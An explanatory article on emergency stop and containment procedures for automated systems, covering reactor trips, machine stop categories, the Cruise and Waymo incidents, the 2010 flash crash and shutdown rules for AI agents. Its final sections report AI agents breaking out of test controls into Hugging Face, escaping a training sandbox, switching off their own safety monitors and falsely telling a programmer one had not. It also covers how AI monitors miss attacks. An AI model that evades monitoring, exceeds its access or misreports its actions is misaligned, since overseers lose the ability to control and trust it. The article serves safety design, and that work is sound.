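# Emergency Shutdown and Containment Procedures for Automated Systems

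## What an emergency stop procedure consists of

An emergency stop procedure is a plan, made in advance, for halting an automated system that is causing harm or is about to, limiting the damage, and bringing the system back into service. Its central and most familiar part is the red button or kill switch. Refineries and chemical plants have long had such devices, in the form of safety instrumented systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji describe kill switches as mechanisms that organisations use to rapidly shut down processes they believe are contributing to a harmful event. That belief may be wrong, and whoever presses the button may not yet know what has gone wrong, so much of the rest of a good procedure is designed to deal with this uncertainty.

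How to stop an AI system in an emergency became a pressing question in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models the company was testing bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Businesses were already letting AI systems act on their behalf. The most powerful systems run across many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it.

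### The parts, in a reactor and in a payments office

A complete procedure has seven parts. It begins with a trigger, such as a measured value crossing a limit, an alert from monitoring software or a customer's telephone complaint. A person or device with the authority to act then orders the stop, and the stop is carried out. Containment limits what the system can still reach or affect, whether or not anyone has switched it off. Responders then check that the stop and the containment worked, restore whatever the incident damaged, and obtain permission to restart. The order varies in real incidents. Responders often contain a system before they stop it, and they may have to contain it again if the check shows that they missed something.

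When a device both triggers and authorizes an emergency stop, engineers call the stop a trip. It happens automatically when a measured value crosses a set limit. The nuclear industry uses the word slightly more broadly. *Scram*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines a reactor trip as any sudden shutdown of a reactor, whether the automatic system or the operator starts it.

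A reactor trip generally begins when instruments detect a departure from normal operation and the automatic control system starts the shutdown, as the European Nuclear Society describes it. Control rods drop or drive quickly into the core, where they absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The fuel still gives off heat after the reaction ends, so pumps must keep moving coolant through the core. The reactor's safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm, therefore requires inserted rods and flowing coolant, which is different from switching everything off. Containment relies largely on the steel and concrete already built around the reactor. The operators then check that the rods went in. The NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* uses the term "anticipated transient without scram" for a foreseen kind of disturbance during which the shutdown system fails. The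 commission regards that system as highly reliable but still counts its failure among the "worst case" accidents that frequently prompt it to regulate. Finally, somebody must establish why the trip occurred before anyone withdraws the rods, since a restart would otherwise bring back the condition that caused it.

It is harder to identify what must be stopped in software than in a nuclear reactor, and software has no equivalent of control rods. An agent is an AI model run in software that lets it act through tools, accounts and networks, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this surrounding software by its usual name, the harness. The harness connects the model to files and accounts and determines which actions the agent can take.

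Suppose a company has 200 agents that pay its suppliers' invoices. Together they pay 40 invoices a minute, averaging £1,500 each, so £60,000 leaves the company's bank account every minute. Each agent pays one invoice every five minutes, an average of £300 a minute.

One morning an alert fires because payments are going to bank accounts that the company has never paid before. The duty engineer, whom the procedure authorises to act alone, orders a stop, and the harness shuts down all 200 agents. But the agents were using access tokens, which are digital passes that a service, here the bank's payment system, accepts as proof of permission until they expire or someone revokes them. Any other program with a copy of a token can still make payments, so the engineer contains the incident by revoking the tokens and cutting the agents' connection to the bank.

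The next step is to check that the agent can no longer access any system and is no longer doing anything, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Payments need a further check. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes a hypothetical case in which someone stops an agent after it has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so staff have to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still open to cancellation.

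The recovery point is the moment to which an organisation restores its data. If the company restores its payment records to a copy that is 20 minutes old, the records lose the last 800 payments, but the £1.2 million has still left the bank account. Agents restarted from those records would find 800 unpaid invoices and might pay them again. Permission to restart is therefore a separate part of the procedure, and the company gives it to the finance director, who must see the records reconciled with the bank's before the agents run again.

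The engineer in this sketch stopped everything, but could have stopped less. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that a broader stop may cause more collateral disruption. Halting one suspect agent out of 200 disturbs almost nobody, but if all of them are faulty, £59,700 a minute continues to flow out. Halting all 200 stops the flow, but leaves 2,400 invoices unpaid for every hour the engineer takes to resolve the problem, and most of those invoices may be proper.

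### Why responders work from a script

Organisations record these steps beforehand in a runbook, a written or automated procedure that responders follow in a given kind of incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, uses the related term "playbook" for steps that people carry out in particular scenarios.

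The most obvious reason to script the procedure is time. If every payment in the invented company were bad, a ten-minute conference call about whether to stop would cost £600,000. Six cyber security agencies from five countries warn, in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. A script can settle in advance what happens while people are still unsure. After the July incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The time limit has to fit the system, though. The invoice-paying company would make 1,200 payments worth £1.8 million in 30 minutes, so a sensible limit there would be a fraction of that time.

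Logs and dashboards can also mislead the people who read them. The agencies describe another hypothetical case, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on and gains the agent's wide permissions. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments. Because all of this happens under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate and people discover the attack late. People may also assume that an incident is over because the dashboard is quiet, while connected services, as Gulf News points out, are still working through earlier instructions. Whoever writes the procedure can include a second source to check, which people may not think of during an incident. For the company, that might be a step requiring the engineer to compare the agents' own log with the bank's list of payments, which the agents cannot edit.

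Operators may not think of stopping a system partly because they are under stress. An engineer woken by an alarm at three in the morning must decide whether to suspend a company's payments, knowing that colleagues will scrutinise the decision later. If the runbook already sets a threshold for stopping, other people have made the hardest judgement in advance, calmly and with the finance department present.

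Somebody must also have the authority to order a stop. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* notes that when AI comes inside a company's purchased software, either the vendor or the customer's chief information officer might claim that authority. Nelson and colleagues write that an incident policy usually specifies which roles can confiscate, disconnect or shut down technology, and that leaders may reserve the largest decisions, such as shutting down a critical service, for themselves. This is reasonable, but it causes delay if the leader cannot be reached. OpenAI's changes since July include clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Some of the policy proposals that Feldgoise and colleagues mention would also let government officials order a stop.

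### What the author of the script did not foresee

A script covers only the situations its author foresaw, and the worst incidents tend to be ones nobody foresaw. Nelson and colleagues write that detailed procedures for every possible situation are impossible. Scripts also go out of date. Their guide once explained in detail how to handle incidents, but the current edition omits most of that because the details change so often and differ so much between technologies that no single fixed document can be kept current.

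The objection is stronger for agents. The six agencies warn that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and that two agents with apparently identical instructions may act differently. A runbook can list most of the ways a pump fails, but nobody can write a comparable list for 200 agents with access to a bank account. A responder who follows the wrong page may do more damage than one who has no page to follow.

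Feldgoise and colleagues set out what anyone ordering a shutdown may need to know: where the incident originates, which is the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The company can answer much of this in advance, without foreseeing the particular accident. It can record who at the bank can freeze the account and on what number to call them, how to revoke 200 tokens at once, and which list of payments to trust afterwards. Nelson and colleagues similarly recommend written procedures for the most common kinds of incident and for the few operations that an emergency might suddenly require, such as rebuilding the system through which all staff log in.

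For situations the script doesn't cover, the agencies recommend that agents stop by default and refer the matter to a human reviewer whenever they are uncertain. This works well for invoices, which can usually wait an hour. It works less well where other services depend on the agent, and IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical ones. It also relies on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty, which a malfunctioning agent may fail to do, so the company still needs a way to stop the agent from outside. Nelson and colleagues would let incident handlers choose containment measures manually, alongside any automatic ones, and expect the choice to be quicker and easier where criteria already exist. On the whole, the objection counts against runbooks that forbid improvisation much more than it does against keeping the bank's telephone number ready.

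### Why the cause matters

Nobody can fill in the origin of the incident beforehand, unlike the other items on that list. Attribution is the responders' judgement about what caused an incident, here chiefly whether the automated system did, and the same alarm calls for different steps depending on the answer. An alert about payments to unfamiliar bank accounts, for example, could have several causes. If a faulty update has made the agents copy account numbers wrongly, the company should stop them until it has repaired the fault. If a thief has altered the suppliers' details in the company's database, the agents are paying exactly what the records show, and clerks who replaced them would pay the thief too. If an intruder is sending in hundreds of false invoices and the agents are rejecting all but a few, stopping them removes the company's best defence. Responders may have to choose before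 they know which case they are in. The six agencies give the example of several agents that approve payments together and produce an error, where the decision is spread over so many steps and fragmentary logs that it is difficult to determine which component was at fault. Responders may also have to work with a partial answer for a while. When Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into its infrastructure, it did not yet know which model was behind the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore asks for both the ability to shut down an agent quickly and records that tie each action to a particular system or user, according to the summary in CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

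## Choosing the state in which the system stops

A system's designers have to decide what state a stop should leave it in before anyone can usefully order one. A desk lamp can just be turned off, but a robot arm holding an engine block above a workbench is harder, because the motors that could injure someone also hold the block up. Factory engineers have faced this problem often enough to have standard terms for it.

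### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories, which the motor manufacturer JVL describes in one of its manuals. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine). The standard's term for this is an uncontrolled stop. A category 1 stop keeps the actuators powered while they bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under power, but leaves the power on afterwards.

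A Category 0 stop suits a machine whose controls may be faulty, since a faulty controller can't be relied on to brake the machine. The *Glossaries* section of one robot's manual lists a fault in the safety-related controls as a reason to use it. But each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path and hit something nearby. Other machines keep turning for a while after losing power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to stay out of the area while a machine coasts down.

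Category 1 is better for a heavy or fast machine that is still under control, because its motors can stop it sooner than friction would. The robot in the manual stays on its path during such a stop, and its power goes off after one second or once the arm has stopped moving.

Category 2 keeps the arm's motors holding the engine block, but designers are not allowed to rely on it in an emergency because a machine with power can still move. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, it is only for changes of operating mode. For loads that would fall when the power goes, the engineering article *Stop Categories* recommends a mechanical brake or similar device, which makes it safe to cut the power.

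### When "off" is the wrong state

A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat and cannot be stopped. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the reactors that were running shut down when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power that their cooling depended on, and three cores melted. A reactor's stopped state therefore has to include cooling that will outlast whatever caused the shutdown.

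A halted trading program leaves financial commitments behind. Suppose a program buys shares and then sells a futures contract to limit the firm's loss if the share price falls. If someone halts the program between the two steps, the firm owns the shares without that protection. Orders the program has already placed also stay live at the exchange, where other traders can accept them until someone cancels them. The program would normally do this, so the firm needs another way to cancel orders after a shutdown. It also needs a person who can decide whether to keep the shares, protect them or sell them, since a hurried sale may push the price down.

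A driverless car that stops may endanger people outside it. By August 2023, San Francisco had received almost 600 reports of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), and officials thought this was probably a fraction of the true number. The fire department had logged about 50 written reports that year of the cars interfering with its work.

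A car in trouble tries to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term overstates the safety of this condition, because the remaining risk need not be minimal. Two incidents in San Francisco show what can go wrong. In 2023 a car moved when it should have stayed where it was, and in 2025 a large number of cars failed to move when they should have.

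### The Cruise collision, October 2023

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing 5th Street, and the impact threw her into the next lane. A driverless car with no passengers, owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, was coming along that lane. The engineering firm Exponent used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

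The car sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before it reached the woman, and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath, and started moving again less than a tenth of a second later. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The second movement was a safety measure. Cruise had scripted several responses to a collision, and the software selected one based on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. A severe collision called for an emergency stop, and a milder one for an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to get out of traffic. The software located the impact based on where it had been tracking the object just beforehand. The woman was lying mostly out of view of the car's lidar (laser sensors), which could detect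 only one raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car, classified the collision as a side impact and selected the pullover response.

Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map miscategorized the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove the car on to find a better one. The procedure was wrong for the situation, but Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

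The manoeuvre ended when a check detected that the left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a sign that the car could no longer drive properly. Koopman writes that without this check, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never identified them as belonging to a person.

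Cruise ranked its fallback stops by how much driving ability the car had left. A car with a moderate fault would pull over at a safe place by the road. A car with a worse fault would slow gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and a car that had lost its main driving system would brake quickly in its lane. This ranking is sensible for faults in the car, but it is of little help when the car is working properly and the danger is underneath it.

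Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed an override from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

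That criticism seems right. A car that waits in its lane after a collision holds up traffic and runs some risk of being hit, but moving off on a mistaken diagnosis may kill the person it has just injured. Staying still was also Cruise's only option that did not depend on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit.

### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the commission that 829 of its driverless cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

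A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, a junction where drivers take turns. If the software is unsure, it asks remote staff to confirm that the car may cross, and the car waits for the answer. This worked for several hours, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. At about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

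Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and notes that some were ordinary traffic delays. In over 96% of the stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 cars stalled, which appears to confuse stops with cars.

The harm a stopped car caused depended mainly on where it was. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes three cars that got in the way of emergency crews. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car before other units could get in. An ambulance that set out at 5.14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and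 the dispatcher who called the company about it was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told driverless-car operators to avoid the area.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services that afternoon and evening, and spent more than two and a half hours on them, apparently mostly on hold. SFCTA reports that, at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the same surge in requests for help had slowed its responses to both the cars and the hotline. The emergency that stopped the cars therefore also made it harder to get them moving.

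Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. An approach that handles each car separately may not work in that situation.

SFMTA says it cannot easily tell from its records how much of the disruption came from Waymo's stranded cars and how much from the power cut. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it believes its busy staff left many unrecorded. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote operator. Without the second figure, outsiders cannot work out how large a surge Waymo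 could handle.

Waymo's cars were waiting for a person before moving, which is roughly what Koopman wanted the Cruise car to do. That is a good rule after a collision, when one car needs attention, but during a power cut hundreds of cars may need attention from the same staff within the same hour. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out cellular networks, and a car that cannot reach the remote staff may wait indefinitely.

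Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Accepting slightly less caution at each junction to avoid blocking many of them seems reasonable, provided that the cars cross dark junctions as well as the company believes.

### What the invoice agents leave behind

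Designers of any automated system need to know, before it fails, what will continue after a stop, who depends on the system, which actions will already be under way and whether anyone can undo the stop.

For the company with 200 invoice agents, the most urgent of these is the money already on its way. Suppose an engineer stops the agents after they have been sending every payment to the wrong account for ten minutes, a total of 400 payments worth £600,000. If the bank holds each instruction for five minutes before releasing the money, it still has the latest 200 payments, worth £300,000. Even with every agent switched off, the bank will keep releasing these payments at £60,000 a minute until somebody cancels them or none are left.

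The company's procedure should therefore list payments under three headings, because staff can do different things about each.

| State | Where the money is | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The bank has the instruction but has not sent the money | Hold or cancel the payment |
| Recallable | The bank has sent the money but may still be able to get it back | Ask the bank to recall it, with no certainty of success |
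| Completed | The recipient has the money and the bank can no longer recall it | Ask the recipient to repay it, or take legal action |

Payments move down the table as time passes, so staff should start at the top. They may not yet know which payments are bad, but they have good reason to hold everything still pending, because they can pay an honest supplier tomorrow but may never recover money from a thief. The company can find out in advance how long payments stay in each state, which depends on the bank and the type of payment.

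To give the bank these instructions, staff also need a separate login or a telephone line that still works when the agents are off. If they normally use the same connection as the agents, cutting it also prevents them from cancelling anything. The company should also look for payments the agents scheduled for later, since Gulf News warns that staff may need to establish whether scheduled work is still active.

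Most of the people who depend on the agents are suppliers. Many can wait a day for their money, but a haulier who refuses to deliver until the company pays could stop a factory. The company can keep a short list of such suppliers and have clerks pay them by hand, after checking the account numbers against a source that the agents cannot change.

Clerks can become a bottleneck, as Waymo's remote staff did. Suppose the company has each agent with a doubtful invoice pause until a clerk checks it, and each check takes three minutes. Two clerks can check 40 invoices an hour. If a faulty update makes all 200 agents request a check at once, the last one waits five hours. The company has to plan for a failure like this as well as for normal days, perhaps by having the agents set doubtful invoices aside and continue with the rest, unless the number of doubtful ones suddenly jumps.

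How the agents stop also affects how easily the company can start them again. If the engineer cuts them off instantly, as in a category 0 stop, up to 200 invoices may be half finished, and an agent may have sent a payment without recording it. If the engineer lets every agent finish its current invoice, the records will be tidier, but up to 200 more payments, worth £300,000, may go out. Something like a category 1 stop mostly avoids both problems. The harness blocks all new payments immediately, gives the agents a few seconds to record what they have already sent, and then shuts them down. If an intruder may be controlling the agents, however, those few seconds are a risk and the records are suspect anyway, so the engineer should cut the agents off at once and use the bank's list to work out what they paid.

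## Deciding what stops automatically and what waits for a person

Even an engineer who acts immediately cannot cut the agents off until an alert has reached a phone and somebody has read it. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast the damage grows.

Suppose the company with 200 invoice agents can absorb a loss of £120,000. If every payment is going to a thief, the company loses that much in two minutes. An engineer might need one minute to receive the alert, two to get to a laptop, five to understand the problem and one to stop the agents. By then the thief has £540,000, and a quicker engineer would not change the result much. But if a rounding error makes the agents overpay every invoice by 1%, the company loses £600 a minute and takes 200 minutes to lose £120,000. The engineer has time to investigate and may be able to fix the error without stopping payments.

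Designers can calculate how much time is available to stop a system by dividing the loss the organisation can accept by the rate at which losses grow. If people would need longer than that to notice, decide and act, the stop has to be automatic. The estimate of how long people need should assume that the engineer is asleep when the alert fires.

### How an industrial trip works

A chemical reaction can get out of control faster than an operator can diagnose it, so chemical plants rely on automatic trips. Suppose a pump feeds a tank whose pressure must stay below a limit. A sensor measures the pressure, a small dedicated computer (the logic) compares the reading with the limit, and a valve shuts off the feed if the reading is too high.

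The plant already has a control system that adjusts the feed from minute to minute, with its own sensor and valve. Engineers keep the trip separate from it because a fault in the control system may be causing the pressure to rise. If the control sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps feeding the tank, and a trip that relied on the same sensor would never activate. Where a closed valve is the safe state, engineers also tend to choose a valve that needs power or compressed air to stay open, with a spring that shuts it when the supply fails. A cut cable then stops the plant instead of leaving it running without protection.

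The invoice company can build the same three parts. Its sensor could be a small program that reads the bank's list of payments. Its logic could be a limit of £30,000 in any one minute to accounts the company has never paid before. The valve would be a block on the agents' connection to the bank. If every payment went to an unfamiliar account, this trip would fire after 30 seconds. The agents should have no permission to change any of these parts.

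### Faults that nobody notices

A trip may sit idle for years, so a jammed trip valve can go unnoticed until the plant needs it, whereas a jammed control valve soon makes the plant run badly enough for operators to notice. Engineers therefore run periodic proof tests to find hidden faults, and estimate how likely the device is to fail if an emergency occurs between tests.

The estimate depends on the rate at which the device develops dangerous hidden faults, λ, and the time between tests, T. If the device was working at its last test, the probability that it has failed t years later is about λt, as long as λt is small. The probability therefore rises linearly from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. An emergency may come at any point in between, so engineers use the average, λT/2.

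A device that develops a dangerous hidden fault once every 50 years on average has a fault rate of 0.02 a year. With yearly tests, its average probability of failure is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, so it would fail in about one emergency out of 100. Testing twice as often would halve that probability. Real devices do somewhat worse, because the formula assumes that every test finds every fault and that staff repair faults immediately.

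Extra sensors can help more than extra tests. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, three sensors measure the same pressure, and the plant trips when any two of them read too high. The arrangement fails only if at least two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the probability that at least two sensors have failed t years after a test is about 3(λt)². The average over the test interval is λ²T², or 0.0004 with the same figures, which is 25 times lower than for a single sensor.

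This calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently, but one technician may miscalibrate all three, or a hard frost may block the pipes leading to them. Suppose such common causes account for 10% of each sensor's faults, or 0.002 a year. Voting doesn't help when all three sensors fail together, so the formula for a single device applies and gives 0.002 × 1 / 2 = 0.001. This is more than double the earlier 0.0004, and a fourth or fifth sensor would not reduce it. Independent faults are now slightly rarer, and adding them brings the total to about 0.0013. The three sensors are still between seven and eight times better than one, rather than 25 times.

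The rest of the trip can fail too. If the three sensors all control a single valve that has a 1% chance of failing, the trip as a whole fails in about 1.1% of emergencies. Nearly all of those failures come from the valve, so spending money on better sensors would barely help.

Common causes are a particular worry for companies that use AI models to watch other AI models, because a monitor that misses something once may miss it every time. Axios reports on a test in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its monitoring ten times against 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each run had independently had a one-in-five chance (eight out of 40) of catching each attack, only about four would have escaped all ten runs. These attacks were presumably harder to spot than most, but the pattern suggests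 that running the same monitor again adds little protection against an attack it cannot recognise. A company would do better to pair an AI monitor with a safeguard as unlike it as possible, such as a fixed limit on how much money can leave an account.

### Stopping for nothing

A trip can also fire when nothing dangerous is happening, which engineers call a spurious trip. In a chemical plant this wastes product, and restarting is often riskier than steady running. Operators may also disable a trip that keeps stopping the plant for no reason.

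The number of sensors that must agree affects both kinds of error. Suppose each sensor has the hidden faults described above and also gives a false high reading once every ten years. If we ignore common-cause failures, the choices compare as follows.

| Readings needed to trip | Chance of failing in an emergency | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor out of one | 0.01 | One every 10 years |
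| One out of two | 0.0001 | One every 5 years |
| Two out of two | 0.02 | Very rare |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | Very rare |

Spurious trips are very rare in the last two arrangements only if staff repair a sensor with a false high reading before another develops the same fault. One out of two is barely safer than two out of three, because common causes add 0.001 to both figures, bringing them to about 0.0011 and 0.0013. For that small gain, a plant would have to accept a spurious trip every five years.

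The invoice company could also require two of three signals, such as unusual sums going to new accounts, an unusual total leaving the bank, and payments that match no approved invoice. The signals would have to come from different sources, because a thief who altered a supplier database could corrupt every signal that relied on it.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

An automatic stop can be very brief. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, traces the plunge to a single firm that was aggressively selling the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, to protect its investments. Drum (2010) puts the sale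 at $4 billion.

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, described the end of the fall in a letter to the SEC. The price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, too fast for a human supervisor to step in. The last six points of that drop took five milliseconds, during which traders' stop orders, standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level, sold about 400 contracts. Stop orders can deepen a fall because each sale may push the price down to the level that triggers the next one.

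A safeguard called Stop Logic then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, starting at 2:45:28 p.m. New York time. The regulators' staff found that selling pressure eased somewhat during the pause and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed, prices stabilised.

Nobody had to know why the price was falling to justify a short pause in trading. A clumsy sale, a faulty trading program and a fraud could all have produced the same few seconds of trading, and a pause would have been reasonable in each case. The regulators' staff took 12 days to publish even preliminary findings and released the final ones on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. An unnecessary pause would also have done little harm, since few traders suffer much from waiting five seconds.

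How much the pause contributed to the recovery is less clear. CME Group pointed out that the E-mini had moved almost in step with share prices until the pause, then stopped falling while shares continued their steep decline. Share markets had no such safeguard. This is decent evidence that the pause helped, although CME was praising its own product and buyers might have returned to the E-mini anyway. The comparison also shows that pausing the E-mini did not immediately protect the share markets.

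FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators agreed the pause had worked well that day, but warned that five seconds could be too short if a big news event moved the market. That seems right, because a brief pause works when buyers need a moment to come back, whereas after bad news the sellers still have a reason to sell when trading resumes. Likewise, if a thief has altered the invoice company's supplier records, they will still be wrong five seconds later, so its trip should stay in effect until a person resets it.

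### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Misbehaviour by an AI agent is harder to measure than pressure or price. OpenAI uses AI monitors to check an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. The monitors' judgements may be wrong, and OpenAI has so far left the decision to stop an agent to people.

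OpenAI described its 30-minute rule on its website on 18 August 2026, and again later that month in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and those teams can end the experiments concerned. Unless they "conclusively determine" within the 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the activity.

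The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI's responders had more latitude in June, when they traced a security alert to a test of the models' hacking abilities and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. The June alert was not a false alarm, so if OpenAI had classed it as severe under the present rule, the responders would have had to pause the test.

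The monitoring behind the rule covers reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and evaluations when they give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. It also covers all other work with tools by the more powerful Astra models. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors work, because the company improved them during its investigation using what it had learned about that incident.

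Under the rule, an agent could keep running for an hour after a monitor detects it without anyone missing a target, because the 30 minutes start only when staff receive the page, and the notification may take another 30 minutes. The rule also depends on somebody answering the page. In August OpenAI was still building a way to terminate an evaluation when the people it had paged did not respond, and described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its "end goal".

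That was still the position on 2 September, when OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were building automated shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an agent later escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and ran for two and a half hours. Staff could still have kept to the 30-minute rule if the page reached them late, but for anyone the agent might have harmed, only the total time it ran matters.

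The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes a more basic problem, which OpenAI disclosed in October. On 3 October an agent doing a coding job inside the company was told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later another internal coding agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It does not yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

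A 30-minute clock that starts with an alert never starts if the agent has turned the alert off. *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that neither of two jobs stopped automatically and that OpenAI has since revised a check it uses to review coding agents.

A chemical engineer would not let the control system rewire the trip, and the spring-closed valve suggests a further remedy. The harness could let an agent act only while a monitor that the agent cannot edit sends a regular signal. If the signal stopped for any reason, the agent would stop too. An agent that removed its monitor would therefore halt its own work. A monitor that crashed would cause a spurious trip, which is a nuisance, but somebody would notice it.

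### Whether to pause or carry on when in doubt

Most alerts about dangerous agents are likely to be false, even if the monitor is very good. Suppose a large company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which one is dangerous, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about ten a day. One alert in 11 is then true if the monitor catches every dangerous session, and one in 21 if it catches only half of them.

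A responder who dismissed every alert as false would therefore be right at least 10 times out of 11, and might become comfortable doing so after a few quiet weeks. This is a good reason to require proof that an alert is false, as OpenAI does, rather than a feeling that it probably is.

Whether to pause an agent depends on the cost of each possible mistake as well as the odds that the alert is true. Suppose one of the invoice company's agents sets off a kind of alert that is true one time in 11, and the agent is due to pay six invoices totalling £9,000 in the next 30 minutes. Letting it continue after a true alert could lose the company the full £9,000, while pausing it after a false one would mean paying six suppliers half an hour late. With ten false alerts for every true one, pausing costs less on average as long as the delay costs less than a tenth of the average payment, or £150 an invoice.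 Half an hour's delay usually costs next to nothing, so the engineer should pause the agent.

A pause is harder to justify if it affects much more than the suspect session. At the large company, investigating 11 alerts for half an hour each takes five and a half hours of staff time a day. That is bearable if each alert pauses only one session, but if each alert paused all of them, the company could lose five and a half hours of everybody's work a day. Managers would soon tell the engineers to make the monitor less sensitive, and it would then miss more dangerous sessions.

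Other systems should carry on by default, as Waymo's cars sometimes should have at dark junctions. If an agent helps to dispatch ambulances and nobody is ready to take over, someone could die if it is paused because of an alert that is probably false. An attacker who learns that alerts cause pauses may also trigger them deliberately, and could shut down the invoice company's payments without breaking into its systems. In such cases it may be possible to hold only the actions that nobody can undo and let the rest continue.

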